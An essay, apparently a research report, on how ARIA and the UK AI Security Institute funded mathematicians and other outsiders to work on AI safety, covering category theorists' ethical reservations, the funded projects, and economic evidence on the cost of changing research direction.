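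Better recruits can't make up for a poor choice of problem. Suppose the funder has a one in five chance of having picked a problem that matters. Hiring people who are 80% likely to solve it, instead of 40%, raises the chance of a useful result from 8% to 16%, but even people certain to solve it would raise that chance only to 20%. ARIA concentrated its theory money on one framework, while AISI spread its money across different projects and can still get a useful result if most of them fail. Spreading the money helps less if the projects share a flaw. The most likely shared flaw is that every discipline was offered the part of alignment that its members already knew how to work on.

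## Why some of the mathematicians hold back

John Baez decided not to join Safeguarded AI, although he understood the programme well enough to explain it to other category theorists and it uses some of his mathematics. Irving's remedy for reluctant specialists is to pose the problem better, but that would not have changed Baez's decision. His reasons suggest that a larger grant wouldn't have either.

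### Baez's reasons

Baez (2025) wrote in *Category Theorists in AI* that applied category theorists are "flocking to AI, because that's where the money is". He did not follow them because he instinctively dislikes hot topics and because he thought people were mainly using AI to make the rich and powerful richer and more powerful. Many of those going were his friends, and he wondered what working on AI would do to them. His point about the rich and powerful would hold even if ARIA's plan worked perfectly, because a provably safe AI system could enrich the same people.

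When ARIA's Creators met in Bristol that August, Baez was watching with "profoundly mixed emotions". He thought the project might make AI better, have various bad effects, or not work at all. A reader, Colin Rust, asked him to explain. Rust accepted that techniques meant for safety can also make AI more capable, as people often say of training models on human feedback, but argued that someone who aims at safety is still more likely to promote it than someone who aims at capabilities. Baez agreed, and said he was happy that ARIA was paying category theorists to do this work instead of building more powerful AI.

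However, he thought the comparison left out most of what a category theorist could do instead. They could stay out of AI, or out of applied category theory altogether. They could also choose applications that are likely to do good, as Tom Leinster did with measures of biodiversity and Baez does with mathematics for epidemic-modelling software. The effect of a grant therefore depends on what the recipient would otherwise have done. If ARIA hires someone who would have gone to an AI company, safety gains a researcher and capabilities research loses one, whereas hiring someone away from epidemic modelling takes a researcher from public health.

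Baez's ideas reached ARIA's programme even though he chose not to work on it himself. Much of his epidemic work uses cospans, which describe a system S by two arrows, A → S ← B. A and B mark the places where other systems can connect, so two systems with a matching boundary can be glued together along it. Baez's structured and decorated cospans add the details needed for a usable model, such as the rate at which people infect each other. They also helped to inspire David Jaz Myers's "double operadic" theory of systems, which Baez expected to play a big role in the programme.

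Baez saw three ways a mathematician could respond: do powerful applied work and try to nudge it towards good uses, avoid such work if the possible harm is large, or stop worrying and let events take their course. He rejected the last as "wilfully avoiding responsibility" and was wavering between the other two. He could happily work on the mathematics of music, which is safe and beautiful, but doing only that would also feel like shirking. He did not tell anyone else to refuse, and few in his field refused. He called it remarkable how many of the UK's applied category theorists had joined.

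### Capucci's reply

Matteo Capucci, one of the category theorists ARIA funded, accepted that people could misuse the results but believed the work would do more good than harm. He hoped, for instance, that it would help to balance electricity grids. He argued that category theorists work too abstractly to rule out harmful uses later, and that retreating to an ivory tower would waste the privilege and resources society has given them. In his view, the best they can do is to present their work in ways that encourage good applications, and to be politically active.

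Baez's work on cospans supports Capucci's premise, since Baez aimed at epidemics and ended up contributing to AI. But joining the programme still has a different effect from abstaining. Anyone can use a published paper on cospans, while someone who spends a year fitting cospans into ARIA's toolkit makes one particular use happen sooner. Capucci's argument from abstraction would also justify a category theorist taking money from a weapons manufacturer. It depends on his separate judgement that this programme will do more good than harm, a judgement Baez felt unable to make.

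Capucci and Baez are closer in their views than they first appear. Capucci's plan to encourage good uses and engage in politics is a version of the first of Baez's three options, and Baez had not ruled that option out.

### The example of the cryptographers

Julian Rohrhuber, responding to Baez on a mailing list for category theorists, compared category theorists' position with that of cryptographers. He cited a 2015 essay by the cryptographer Phillip Rogaway, which opens with the nuclear physicists of the post-war years. Rohrhuber credited the 1955 Russell–Einstein Manifesto, which warned of the danger of nuclear war, with paving the way for the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Rogaway wrote that ignoring the politics of cryptography does not make it go away and tends to make cryptographers' work "less relevant or socially useful". Rohrhuber thought this applied especially to category theorists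 who contribute to AI, because the technology is part of "an arms race of sorts".

This is an argument for taking responsibility, which researchers can do by joining as well as by refusing. Some cryptographers have since joined. Researchers from cryptography and other fields founded RESI, the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence, as an independent non-profit. They want to do for AI safety what cryptographers did for secrecy, by turning a vague idea into exact definitions and then building mechanisms that provably satisfy them. They also plan to look for impossibility results, which would show that a problem needs restating. The founders say that technical success will also require influencing policy and regulation, so they are not using the mathematics to avoid politics.

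### Suspicion of the funder

Tom Leinster had doubts about ARIA itself. It seemed to him to have quickly become a major British funder from nothing. Its emails contained a lot of management-speak and buzzwords but did not explain "in plain English what they actually are or do". He also thought it had links to the military and intelligence world, because he had read somewhere that it was trying to be a British DARPA. An agency can copy DARPA's way of choosing projects without working for the armed forces, and Leinster gave no other evidence. But given DARPA's verified helicopter, it is natural for a mathematician to suspect that formal verification has military links.

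Leinster put his question to David Corfield, a philosopher whom ARIA was funding as an independent researcher. Corfield replied that taking part had largely been "great fun". He had met many people who think in terms of category theory and had learned from them about subjects such as the semantics of programming languages. He said he had seen nothing to make him suspicious and thought the programme's goal was ambitious and worthy.

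That answers Leinster's question about what working with ARIA had been like, but it gives little information about who will use the tools, which a theorist a few months into the first phase was not well placed to know. Corfield also mentioned that he was finally working on an idea he had had several years earlier, about the modes of inference described by the American philosopher Charles Peirce. This would reassure a colleague who fears that ARIA controls its researchers, but it might not reassure a funder worried about relabelling.

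### Symbolica

Baez cited the story of the company Symbolica as another reason for caution. His account is second-hand, and he says the people involved no longer discuss it publicly because of non-disclosure agreements.

According to Baez, George Morgan founded Symbolica after leaving Tesla, where he had worried that current deep-learning techniques could not scale to solve every problem. The billionaire Vinod Khosla gave him $2 million in seed money. Morgan first based his approach on hypergraphs, in which a single edge can join any number of points. Then a group of researchers wrote a position paper proposing category theory as a general theory of neural-network architectures, which pushed the company in a new direction. Khosla liked it and invested another $30 million. Morgan hired several category theorists but was never fully convinced and still wanted to pursue hypergraphs. After continued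 disagreements, he fired some of them and had one summarily removed from the office. Another resigned.

Baez concluded that someone who raises a fortune on a researcher's idea may then be able to fire the researcher. Symbolica was a start-up selling AI, so its story is weak evidence about public research grants. Still, it shows two risks for any specialist who moves to a new field for money. The person in charge may lose faith in the specialist's methods, and a contract may stop the specialist from telling colleagues what happened.

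### The Fields medallists' declaration

By September 2026, distrust of AI companies had spread far beyond category theory. On 8 September, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, using thousands of AI agents over 88 hours. The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster accused the company of seizing on the problem after hearing of his research and copying the unusual approach he and a collaborator had spent months developing. OpenAI denied having any access to their work.

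Three days later, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, published a declaration. One of them, Terence Tao, posted the text on his blog and invited others to sign (*A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, Tao 2026). The medallists wrote that the goals of AI companies and of the mathematical community are "severely misaligned". They meant a conflict between two groups of people, whereas alignment researchers usually use the word for a gap between what a system does and what people intend.

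The medallists argue that companies using famous problems as benchmarks are optimising for a proxy for understanding, a mistake alignment researchers would recognise. Solving these problems used to be a good proxy because a solution was a reliable sign of new insight, and mathematicians would then spend years discussing and simplifying it until a student could learn it from a textbook. The medallists fear that the companies will produce a flood of true-or-false answers that nobody has absorbed, with too little credit to earlier work. They also worry about students, who learn to do research by struggling with problems.

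None of this is a reason to refuse safety work. The medallists did not ask anyone to turn down grants or stop using AI, which they said could enhance "genuine mathematical study". Five days later, 42 mathematicians who are Fellows or foreign members of the Royal Society, the UK's science academy, wrote to its president about the danger AI poses to humanity (Green, 2026, *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk*). They expressed "extreme concern" and called the situation an emergency, according to Times Higher Education's *Royal Society urged to declare AI ‘emergency’*. Tao supported this letter too, but his collaborations with the AI industry made him ineligible to sign it.

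Not all of the mathematicians most visibly moving towards safety work signed the declaration. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in July 2026 and immediately announced that he was leaving mathematical research for AI safety, did not sign it. Timothy Gowers, another medallist, did not sign it either. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Gowers (2026) explained that some mathematicians mainly want to understand and others mainly want to solve problems, and that he did not want to call either temperament wrong. A funder therefore can't tell from the declaration who would accept a grant.

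Someone who values understanding and teaching may dislike a programme that counts theorems, which a funder may want to consider when deciding what to offer. M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, made a related criticism of mathematics itself in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). He argued that universities have long rewarded people for producing papers, so it would be strange to blame machines for becoming good at it.

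The earlier *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorsed in June, comes closer to Baez's position. Its more than 150 initial backers named warfare and mass surveillance among the possible harms of AI and urged mathematicians to "if necessary withdraw from harmful work", according to The Straits Times' *Mathematicians say ‘don't believe hype’ on AI capabilities*. Each mathematician still has to decide whether a programme like ARIA's counts as harmful.

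### What a funder can change

Leinster's complaint about language is the easiest to fix. A funder can state in ordinary words where its money comes from, who it expects to use the results and whether any defence body has a say. If one does, some people will decline, but they would probably have left later when they found out.

Many mathematicians who are willing to deal with AI companies want to remain independent of them. When OpenAI approached several about an external advisory board, they instead formed their own group, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), with OpenAI's agreement. Its members are unpaid, publish their recommendations and will advise any company whose models are likely to affect mathematics significantly. They include Gowers and Martin Hairer, who did sign the medallists' declaration. Researchers who need a salary cannot work unpaid, but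 a funder can let them publish criticism and help choose the problems. In October 2026, 32 mathematicians at a Harvard meeting recommended partnerships with industry and government to advance AI safety, among other aims, provided that the mathematics community guides them (Harvard CMSA, *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI*, 2026).

Tsimerman first said he would join OpenAI's safety team, but in September he co-founded the Mathematical AI Safety Institute (MAISI) with Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher at Berkeley. Jackson reports in *Ich habe Angst um unsere Sicherheit* that MAISI is hiring dozens of theorists with an initial $10 million from the American funder Coefficient Giving. The institute will work with OpenAI and other laboratories but belongs to none of them.

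Control over results is harder to offer because the mathematicians' objections conflict. ARIA's requirement to publish everything openly protects its Creators from the silence that followed the departures at Symbolica, since a theorist whom ARIA drops can keep discussing the work and building on it. But the same open licences let an arms company or an AI developer use the software without asking. A funder could restrict those uses, but would lose the openness that lets outsiders check the tools. Even then, no licence would cover the mathematical ideas themselves.

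Other obstacles are beyond the control of a research agency like ARIA, which cannot slow the race to build AI or decide who profits from the technology. Baez was pessimistic partly because safety was being given less priority than that race, and he noted that neither Britain nor the United States had signed the international statement on AI at the Paris summit in February 2025.

Some people also avoid the subject for private reasons. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) admits that he had resisted thinking about it because he feared finding moral responsibilities he didn't want. He wondered whether he could look his young grandson in the face if he came to believe the danger was great and did little about it. An invitation from Tsimerman to join MAISI's scientific advisory panel changed his mind. He was no expert and was less worried than Tsimerman,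 but he accepted because the stakes were high and he wanted more people to think seriously about them. He calculates that if mathematicians could lower the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, they would save more than eight million lives in expectation.

An invitation from a respected colleague might not persuade Baez, who already knew many of the people in ARIA's programme. When a commenter suggested a line of research he could join "without any reservations", he said he was "not that kind of guy". A funder that raises its offer until such people accept would be paying them to set aside their doubts about how others will use the work, and a safety programme needs people with those doubts.

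## Who applied and who was funded

ARIA found enough category theorists despite Baez's doubts. In its April 2024 call, it expected to make 10 to 16 theory awards. It now lists 22 TA1.1 projects, seven of which have closed.

ARIA's list gives no budgets. If ARIA kept to its ceiling of £3.5 million for the first year, the average award was about £159,000, well below the £219,000 to £350,000 that the call implied. That would pay for roughly one postdoctoral researcher at a British university for a year, or perhaps two, including overheads. But ARIA may have added some of the 22 projects in the second phase, after the first year, for which it had estimated another £1.9 million. With that money included, the average is about £245,000 per project, which is within the original range.

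ARIA made 22 awards, more than expected, but it lists the winners without the number of applications. The number of awards alone doesn't show whether interest was also higher than expected, because 22 awards could have come from 30 proposals or from 300.

### The 22 theory projects

The table sorts the projects by their leads' main published work before 2024, to show whether the money brought in new people. "Alignment" means a lead was already writing about how to make advanced AI act as intended. "Learning systems" means a lead had already worked on proving things about neural networks or about agents that learn by trial and error. "Neither" covers everyone else.

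| Lead | Institution | Subject of the project | Record before 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanessa Kosoy | ALTER | Learning theory for AI safety | Alignment |
| Alessandro Abate | Oxford | Certifying AI agents | Learning systems |
| Mirco Giacobbe | Birmingham | Certificates for behaviour over time | Learning systems |
| Ekaterina Komendantskaya, Robert Atkey | Southampton and Heriot-Watt; Strathclyde | A quantitative logic for verified machine learning | Learning systems |
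| Radu Calinescu | York | Modelling and verifying random systems | Learning systems (doubtful) |
| Fabio Zanasi | University College London | String diagrams for probabilistic processes | Neither (doubtful) |
| Ohad Kammar | Edinburgh | A core calculus for random processes | Neither |
| Sam Staton | Oxford | Categorical probability | Neither |
| Nobuko Yoshida | Oxford | Protocols for distributed processes | Neither |
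| Alexandra Silva | University College London and Cornell | Automated reasoning about randomised networks of machines | Neither |
| David Jaz Myers | Topos Research UK | Double categorical systems theory | Neither |
| Matteo Capucci | Independent | A logic of specification languages | Neither |
| David Corfield | Independent | Philosophy and applied category theory | Neither |
| Jade Master, Zans Mihejevs | Glasgow Lab for AI Verification | Programming with categories | Neither |
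| Filippo Bonchi | Pisa | Measuring distances between behaviours | Neither |
| Amar Hadzihasanovic | Tallinn | Petri nets with several modes | Neither |
| Pawel Sobocinski | Tallinn | Diagrams for probabilistic logic | Neither |
| Alex Kavvos | Bristol | Event structures as world models | Neither |
| Nicola Gambino | Manchester | Profunctors as a common semantics | Neither |
| Fernando Rosas | Sussex | World models at several scales | Neither |
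| Stefano Gogioso | Hashberg Ltd | Faster calculations for checking neural networks | Neither |
| Vineet Rajani, Dominic Orchard | Kent | Types for probabilistic programs | Neither |

One project had a lead from alignment, four had leads who had worked on verifying learning systems, and 17 had neither.

Kosoy is the clear case of someone ARIA did not have to recruit. She had been writing about alignment for years, and infra-Bayesianism came out of that work. ARIA's funding may still have let her do more.

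The second group's earlier work was closer to AI safety than the category theorists' was. Abate had trained agents to satisfy conditions written in temporal logic, such as always avoiding one area and eventually reaching another. Giacobbe had worked on "shields" that check a few moves ahead and block a game-playing agent's unsafe actions, a small version of the gatekeeper ARIA first wanted. Komendantskaya and Atkey had helped create Vehicle, a language that lets an engineer specify once what a neural network must do and use that specification in both an automatic verifier and a proof assistant. All of them were already trying to get guarantees about systems that nobody wrote line by line, though few people in alignment would have counted them as colleagues.

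Two leads could be classified either way. Calinescu mostly verified software that adapts while it runs, though he had also worked on controllers for machines that use deep learning for perception. Zanasi had co-written a category-theoretic account of how neural networks learn, but it described training and did not try to prove that a trained network was safe. The last group has 16 to 18 projects, depending on how these two are classified. A project's title is a poor guide to its lead's past work. Gogioso's project was about verifying neural networks, but he had mostly worked on quantum theory. A thorough search of all 25 leads' publications might change how others are classified, but many would have to change to alter the majority.

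So at least seven in ten of the projects went to people from outside. That's good evidence against the simplest version of the claim by MIRI's advisers that academics won't work on problems they didn't choose. These academics accepted a problem chosen by ARIA, although ARIA left them plenty of room to pick their part of it.

Many of them continued with the mathematics they already used. Kammar and Staton, for example, had helped to introduce quasi-Borel spaces in 2017. Standard probability theory handles random numbers well, but it has no general way to handle spaces of functions similarly. Quasi-Borel spaces provide one, so a modeller can treat a whole unknown curve, such as a patient's response to a drug, as random. According to Baez, Kammar's ARIA project uses these spaces as a setting for random processes and adds a syntax that software can check and keep under version control. His team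 also planned to connect it to the other teams' formalisms.

Most of the people the money reached were not project leads. Baez named 26 people across the nine category theory projects he described. Nine of them were on Staton's team, and one, Owen Lynch, was on two teams. If the other 13 projects had teams of similar size, TA1.1 involved about 60 people, though some may have given it only a few hours a week. Six of the 22 projects had leads outside universities, whom an ordinary British research council would have found harder to fund.

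### Topos Research UK and the Glasgow lab

One ARIA award led three researchers to start moving to Britain. Sophie Libkind, David Jaz Myers and Owen Lynch were young category theorists at the Topos Institute, a mathematics research institute in Berkeley, when their proposal won funding. Topos was opening a second branch in Britain with several other researchers, and by August 2025, according to Baez, ARIA was paying most of the branch's costs.

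Their project, double categorical systems theory, is supposed to let domain experts, programmers and AI assistants design and inspect a model together. The team included David Spivak, also of Topos, and James Fairbanks at the University of Florida. It planned to study when a simpler model can safely replace a detailed one, and to find data formats for storing models. Myers was at first also supposed to integrate the formalisms that all the other teams were designing. *Safeguarded AI (Part 2)* (2025), a post on Baez's blog Azimuth, calls this a huge job.

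Topos probably would not have opened a British branch at that moment without ARIA. But the branch's three founders had already been working full-time at an institute devoted to category theory. Changing country and taking on a new application was a smaller change for them than moving into AI safety would be for a number theorist with a permanent chair.

The Glasgow Lab for AI Verification, or Glaive, is a non-profit company that applies category theory to AI verification. Its people include Neil Ghani and Jules Hedges, as well as its ARIA team of Jade Master, Zans Mihejevs, André Videla and Dylan Braithwaite. The team is designing a type theory, a formal language with built-in rules about which expressions make sense, for programming with categories. Existing languages cannot fully express some of the constructions that category theorists use every day, so programmers have to approximate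 them. The team wants to write these constructions exactly and then use them to prove theorems that Safeguarded AI needs.

Baez reported that ARIA supports Glaive, but not whether the lab would exist without that support. The AI start-up Symbolica had previously hired Ghani, so at least one of the category theorists around ARIA's programme had already been willing to work on AI for a company.

Attendance at the programme's meetings gives a rough check on its size. Fifty people came to Bristol in August 2025, and 60 came to Edinburgh that November. Those figures fit an estimate of about 60 theorists if most of them attended. However, software engineers also came, and a researcher who attends a two-day workshop may do little between workshops.

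### The software teams

ARIA set aside four times as much money for software as for the first year of theory. ARIA (2025) divided the software work into a "Backend", TA1.2, which would turn the theorists' language into a working program, and "Human-Computer Interfaces", TA1.3, which would help experts in a subject write and refine models of it. The backend needed type checking and proof checking, so one would expect to find proof-assistant developers there.

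Innovate UK Business Connect told applicants to the call that ARIA was primarily looking for software development organisations with strong mathematics for the backend and strong design skills for the interfaces. A university group that develops a proof assistant could apply, but it would be competing with companies that build software for clients. ARIA planned to combine several teams and did not expect any one applicant to have all the skills.

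HASH, a start-up that makes simulation and data software, leads TA1.3. Its chief executive, Dei Vilkinsons, announced the role in May 2026. HASH had already worked on the programme's applications through a project on drug supply chains, for which ARIA says the team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry. HASH also makes an editor for Petri nets, which are diagrams of tokens moving between places. They can represent, for example, stock moving through a factory. One of the theory projects in Tallinn is also about Petri nets.

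Vilkinsons wrote that ARIA's requirements "closely track a stack we've been building for years". This is a good reason to hire HASH but not to call it a recruit, because ARIA was buying a product line already heading in its direction. Some of the money may still reach specialists indirectly, since HASH was advertising for researchers in formal verification, among other fields.

ARIA's list of Creators includes no TA1.2 teams. ARIA's *Funded projects* describes the people behind the programme as experts in category theory, formal verification and sociotechnical integration, which is too broad to use for a count. The most visible builders of proof tools, such as Komendantskaya and Atkey with Vehicle, and the Glaive team, are on the theory list. So there is much better evidence that ARIA attracted applied category theorists than that it attracted proof-assistant developers. Verification engineers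 may find the 2026 call more appealing, because ARIA asked for security-critical software with proofs, which they already produce.

### The Alignment Project's first round

AISI received over 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101, about one in eight, and funded 60 of those. The winners were in only eight countries, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

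Newcomers had to compete with people who already knew the subject. AISI assessed initial applications for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and team capability. Applicants got no credit for being new to alignment, and it may have put them at a disadvantage on relevance and actionability. The help that AISI's researchers gave with full proposals would have reduced any disadvantage slightly, but only for the 101 applicants who reached that stage.

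AISI describes the winners as coming from fields "like mathematics, learning theory, economics, cognitive science and more". It names all 60 in a separate list but does not say how many belong to each field or how many are new to alignment. Between them, AISI, a Canadian partner and a Stanford department publicised nine projects, which give a partial picture.

Several of the nine look like what Irving had in mind. The economists Dirk Bergemann, at Yale, and Stephen Morris, at MIT, study how rules and information shape what people do. They are now asking how designers could shape an AI system's behaviour by choosing what it remembers and forgets, which nobody can do with a human employee. Yudkowsky wished that half of the people going into string theory had gone into alignment, and Eva Silverstein, a string theorist at Stanford, has started working on it. She and her colleague Surya Ganguli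 are working on a training method that borrows from mechanics. The model's parameters move like a ball that rolls without friction and keeps the same total energy. Physicists can calculate how such a ball divides its time between different regions, so the researchers hope to predict where training will end up.

The Canadian partner, the research institute CIFAR, added four more projects. Brooks (2026) reports in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* that each gets $165,000 for a year, with a possible second, but does not say whether the four count towards AISI's 60. In one of them, Yonatan Kahn, a professor at the University of Toronto, wants to train models on simulated particle collisions. He can generate this data from known physics, so he can check whether a model has found the quantities that produced it, which nobody can do with text from the internet.

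Bei Jiang, a statistician at the University of Alberta, will work on failures too rare for ordinary testing to catch. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in ten million conversations. A tester who runs a million conversations has about a 90% chance of missing it, while a company whose model has a billion conversations should expect a hundred failures. Statisticians have standard tools for rare events, and Brooks notes that people who evaluate language models rarely use them. The other two Canadian projects apply game theory to groups of AI agents and statistics to corrective training.

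Others among the nine were already in AI safety. One grant went to LawZero, the non-profit that Yoshua Bengio founded to build AI that is safe by design. Bengio co-wrote the 2024 paper on guaranteed-safe AI and is one of the Alignment Project's expert advisers, though AISI had expert reviewers and a moderation board assess the full proposals. Ganguli was also in the field already. Open Philanthropy, the American funder now called Coefficient Giving, had earlier recommended $15.7 million for alignment research on deep learning and listed him among the recipients. The string theorist on his team may be new to the field.

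The last two projects come from Stanford. Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* reports that in one, Ben Van Roy will build a mathematical model of how training can produce a misaligned system that poses a catastrophic risk. In the other, John Duchi, Van Roy and Ramesh Johari will study what data an agent needs to reflect people's honest preferences. Both projects are clearly about alignment, whatever the researchers worked on before.

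None of the nine has a lead known mainly for category theory, proof assistants or complexity theory. We can infer little about the other projects from this, because press offices prefer famous names and subjects that are easy to explain. But AISI had made a particular effort to reach researchers in these areas. When Irving posted his invitation on the Lean forum, he said that a core theme of the fund was getting more experts in complexity theory, learning theory and software verification to work on safety. The only person who replied publicly asked why complexity theory was included. Irving had asked anyone interested to email, so the private response may have been better.

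The promised second round seems not to have happened, perhaps because the money had run out. In February, AISI said that £27 million was available in total, but it now says that it awarded over £27 million in the first round alone, an average of about £450,000 per project. It gives no reason for the change of plan. Anyone who heard about alignment from the first round and spent the spring preparing a proposal for the second would have been unable to submit it.

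### Interest at a price

Eight hundred applications for grants of up to £1 million show how many people want to work on alignment when that much money is available. Academics often apply for grants they don't get, and the first step here was only a short expression of interest. Some applicants had probably worried about AI for years and been waiting for a chance to work on it, while others had a model of, say, bargaining or particle physics and noticed a fund that might pay for it. The total doesn't distinguish between these groups. AISI could learn more by offering smaller grants for the same work and seeing who still applied.

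Some of the work also had other funders. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), a paper about training done between a model's first general training and its final tuning, acknowledges grants from both the Alignment Project and Coefficient Giving. Perhaps neither grant would have been enough alone. Or the paper might have appeared without any British money, in which case AISI added a little to existing research but did not recruit anyone.

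Applied category theorists could often take a job instead of a grant. In early 2025, Baez listed several companies that employed them or used their methods on AI. Tai-Danae Bradley was at SandboxAQ, which works on AI and quantum technology, and VERSES had hired two category theorists to develop tools for approximate Bayesian inference. Conexus AI was using category theory to combine databases and to check the output of language models. ARIA may therefore have recruited some people who would otherwise have worked on AI outside safety. If so, they appear in the table as newcomers to AI, although the grant changed only which part of the field they joined.

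ARIA required every applicant to say what they would do without the money. According to the AI Security Institute's *Grants*, AISI's separate Challenge Fund, which pays up to £200,000 per project, only funds research that "would not otherwise occur without this funding". Neither funder has published what applicants said or what happened to the people it rejected.

AISI is better placed to find out, because it could follow the 41 shortlisted applicants it rejected. Its researchers had helped them write a full proposal, so they had the same introduction to alignment as the winners and came close to getting the same funding.

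## What it costs to change a scientist's direction

Most of ARIA's theory projects went to people from outside alignment, but many of them kept using the same mathematics as before. Economists who study science would have expected this, because they have found that researchers want a lot of money for even a small change of topic, and that work done after a large change tends to have less impact.

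### The price of a new topic

The most direct estimate comes from *The Elasticity of Science* (2020) by Kyle Myers, an economist at Harvard Business School. Myers studied the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research. The NIH usually lets scientists propose their own projects, but it also issues calls for research on particular subjects, such as brain tumours in children, and sets aside roughly $2 million to $3 million for each call. Congress asks for some of these subjects, and NIH staff told Myers that they choose others to fill gaps in what they fund.

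Myers first had to measure how far a scientist would need to move to answer each call. He compared the text of the call with the scientist's earlier papers, using an algorithm designed to find related articles in PubMed, a database of biomedical research. The similarity of two documents a and b is

Sim(a, b) = Σ λ(a) λ(b) / f,

summed over all topics. Here f is how common a topic is across all documents, and λ rises with the number of times a document mentions it. Rare topics therefore count for more. If the name of a virus is a hundred times rarer than the word "infection", sharing it adds a hundred times as much to the score for the same number of mentions.

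Myers then looked at who applied. About 140,000 scientists could have answered the calls, which gave him 20 million pairs of a scientist and a call. The scientist applied in only about one pair in 1,800. Both money and similarity raised the odds, so he could compare the two effects to work out what it costs to change a scientist's direction. If an extra $1 million attracts as many applications as a certain increase in similarity, then it costs $1 million to get scientists to move that much further. He also had to account for competition, because a generous call draws more rivals, which makes it less appealing. Scientists can't count their rivals in advance, so he approximated the number each would expect by adding up everyone's predicted chance of applying.

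Myers found that moving a scientist's research by one standard deviation takes a fourfold increase in funding, or an extra $1 million a year, according to the abstract of an early version quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018). One standard deviation is a small move. For example, a virologist who has tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys might naturally test a dengue vaccine in the same species next. Testing a DNA vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV, also in rhesus monkeys, is about one standard deviation further away. The virologist would need to expect four times as much funding to choose that project over the dengue vaccine. Myers (2019), in *Scientist led or mission oriented*, also estimated that scientists would expect roughly $4 million for a 30% change in their research, much more than the NIH awards under any of its common grants.

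The NIH paid a much smaller premium than that. In their first year, awards from targeted calls were about 9% larger than other awards in the same research areas. The calls could still draw applicants because they mostly attracted scientists whose work was already close to the topic. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being in the top 1% for similarity to a call's topic had roughly 100 times the effect on applications of being at the 80th percentile.

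Myers used the way the NIH divides its budget to test whether the money changed what the winners did. Panels of scientists grade proposals by scientific field, but separate institutes, each responsible for certain diseases, pay for them. Two equally good proposals can have different chances of being funded because one institute has more money that year. Winners published more than losers, and their papers were closer to the subject of the call, but both differences faded after four to five years.

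The results on productivity are more encouraging for funders. Targeted grants led to more publications than ordinary grants did, apparently because they attracted more productive scientists, and Myers concluded that this may more than offset the extra cost. Dinerstein (2019) reports in *How Do We Redirect Scientific Investigation?* that an early version of the study put the increase from winning a targeted grant at 16% to 24%. A funder can therefore benefit from a targeted call without redirecting anyone very far, by attracting strong researchers who already work close to the topic. This helps less in AI safety, because few verification specialists were working close to the field.

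### The pivot penalty

Researchers who do move may find that their new work is less successful. Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025) measured this in *The pivot penalty in research*, published in Nature, which covers about 26 million papers as well as US patents. They compared the journals that each new paper cited with those that its authors' papers had cited over the previous three years. If u and v list how often each journal appears in the old and new references, the size of the pivot is

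1 − (u · v) / (|u| |v|).

The pivot is 0 when a new paper cites the same journals in the same proportions as the author's earlier work, and 1 when the two have no journals in common. Suppose 80% of a theorist's earlier references were to a category theory journal and 20% to a logic journal. If a new paper takes 40% of its references from the category theory journal and 60% from a machine learning journal, the pivot is 0.46.

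7.4% of the papers with the smallest pivots were among the 5% most cited in their field and year, compared with 2.2% of those with the largest pivots. The pattern holds in nearly every field and has grown stronger over five decades.

People might pivot because their work is already going badly, which would produce the same pattern even if pivoting did not itself reduce impact. Hill and colleagues therefore looked at researchers who had an outside reason to move, such as the retraction of a paper they had been building on. The further these researchers moved, the less impact their new work had. COVID-19 also drew in researchers from across science, and those who moved furthest from their earlier work again had less impact.

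The penalty for changing direction remained substantial even among researchers with grants, but few of those grants were meant to support such a change. Myers knew of no grant that paid scientists just to change the focus of their laboratories, since funders almost always expect new results. ARIA's theory call also required results, the first after three months. A grant that pays for a year of study before any theorems are due might work better, but we can't tell from these data.

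*The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) found that people who apply for a PhD in a new discipline are already at a disadvantage, before they have much reputation to lose. Those who enrolled were less likely to graduate and no more likely to produce exceptional research. There is suggestive evidence that a recommendation from someone who publishes in the new discipline cuts the disadvantage in admissions by about three quarters. AISI's research sponsors might help mathematicians in a similar way, if willing to vouch for them to other alignment researchers.

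Staying put can also hurt a researcher when the field is changing quickly. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) reports that machine learning researchers who kept rigidly to their earlier directions during the rise of deep learning went on publishing but gradually lost influence over the decade. A category theorist who expects AI to transform mathematics may therefore lose less by moving than the pivot penalty suggests.

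### One theorist's choice

An example with invented numbers shows why the length of a grant matters. A category theorist on a temporary contract spends half her time teaching and publishes two papers a year. A safety grant would pay for all her time. After eight months learning the new subject, she could publish four papers a year. The mathematics departments that might hire her next count a safety paper as three quarters of a paper in category theory. If the grant ends, she returns to teaching and her old research, and needs four months to catch up.

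If a paper in a researcher's existing field counts as one point, she will earn six points over three years if she turns the grant down. If she accepts one year of funding, she will have four months to write after learning the subject, enough for one and a third safety papers, which are worth one point in total. Without a renewal, she then spends four months catching up in her old field and earns 3⅓ points in the remaining 20 months, for a total of 4⅓. If the funder extends the grant to three years, she has 28 months to write and earns seven points. If the chance of renewal is p, her expected total from accepting is 4⅓ + 2⅔p, which equals the six points from declining when p = 62.5%.

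| Length of first grant | Points after three years, no renewal | Points if extended to three years | Chance of renewal needed to match staying |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 4.3 | 7 | 62.5% |
| Two years | 5.3 | 7 | 40% |
| Three years | 7 | 7 | None |

If she thinks renewal is as likely as not, she should refuse the one-year grant and accept the two-year one.

The one-year grant suits a colleague whose proposal is close to his existing research. Suppose he teaches as much as she does but needs only two months to prepare, departments count his new papers in full, and he has nothing to catch up on afterwards. He would have 7⅓ points after three years, even without a renewal. A funder that offers everyone one year will therefore attract more people like him than like her. Some people in her position who care a great deal about AI safety will still apply, because they value safety papers more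 than their next employer does.

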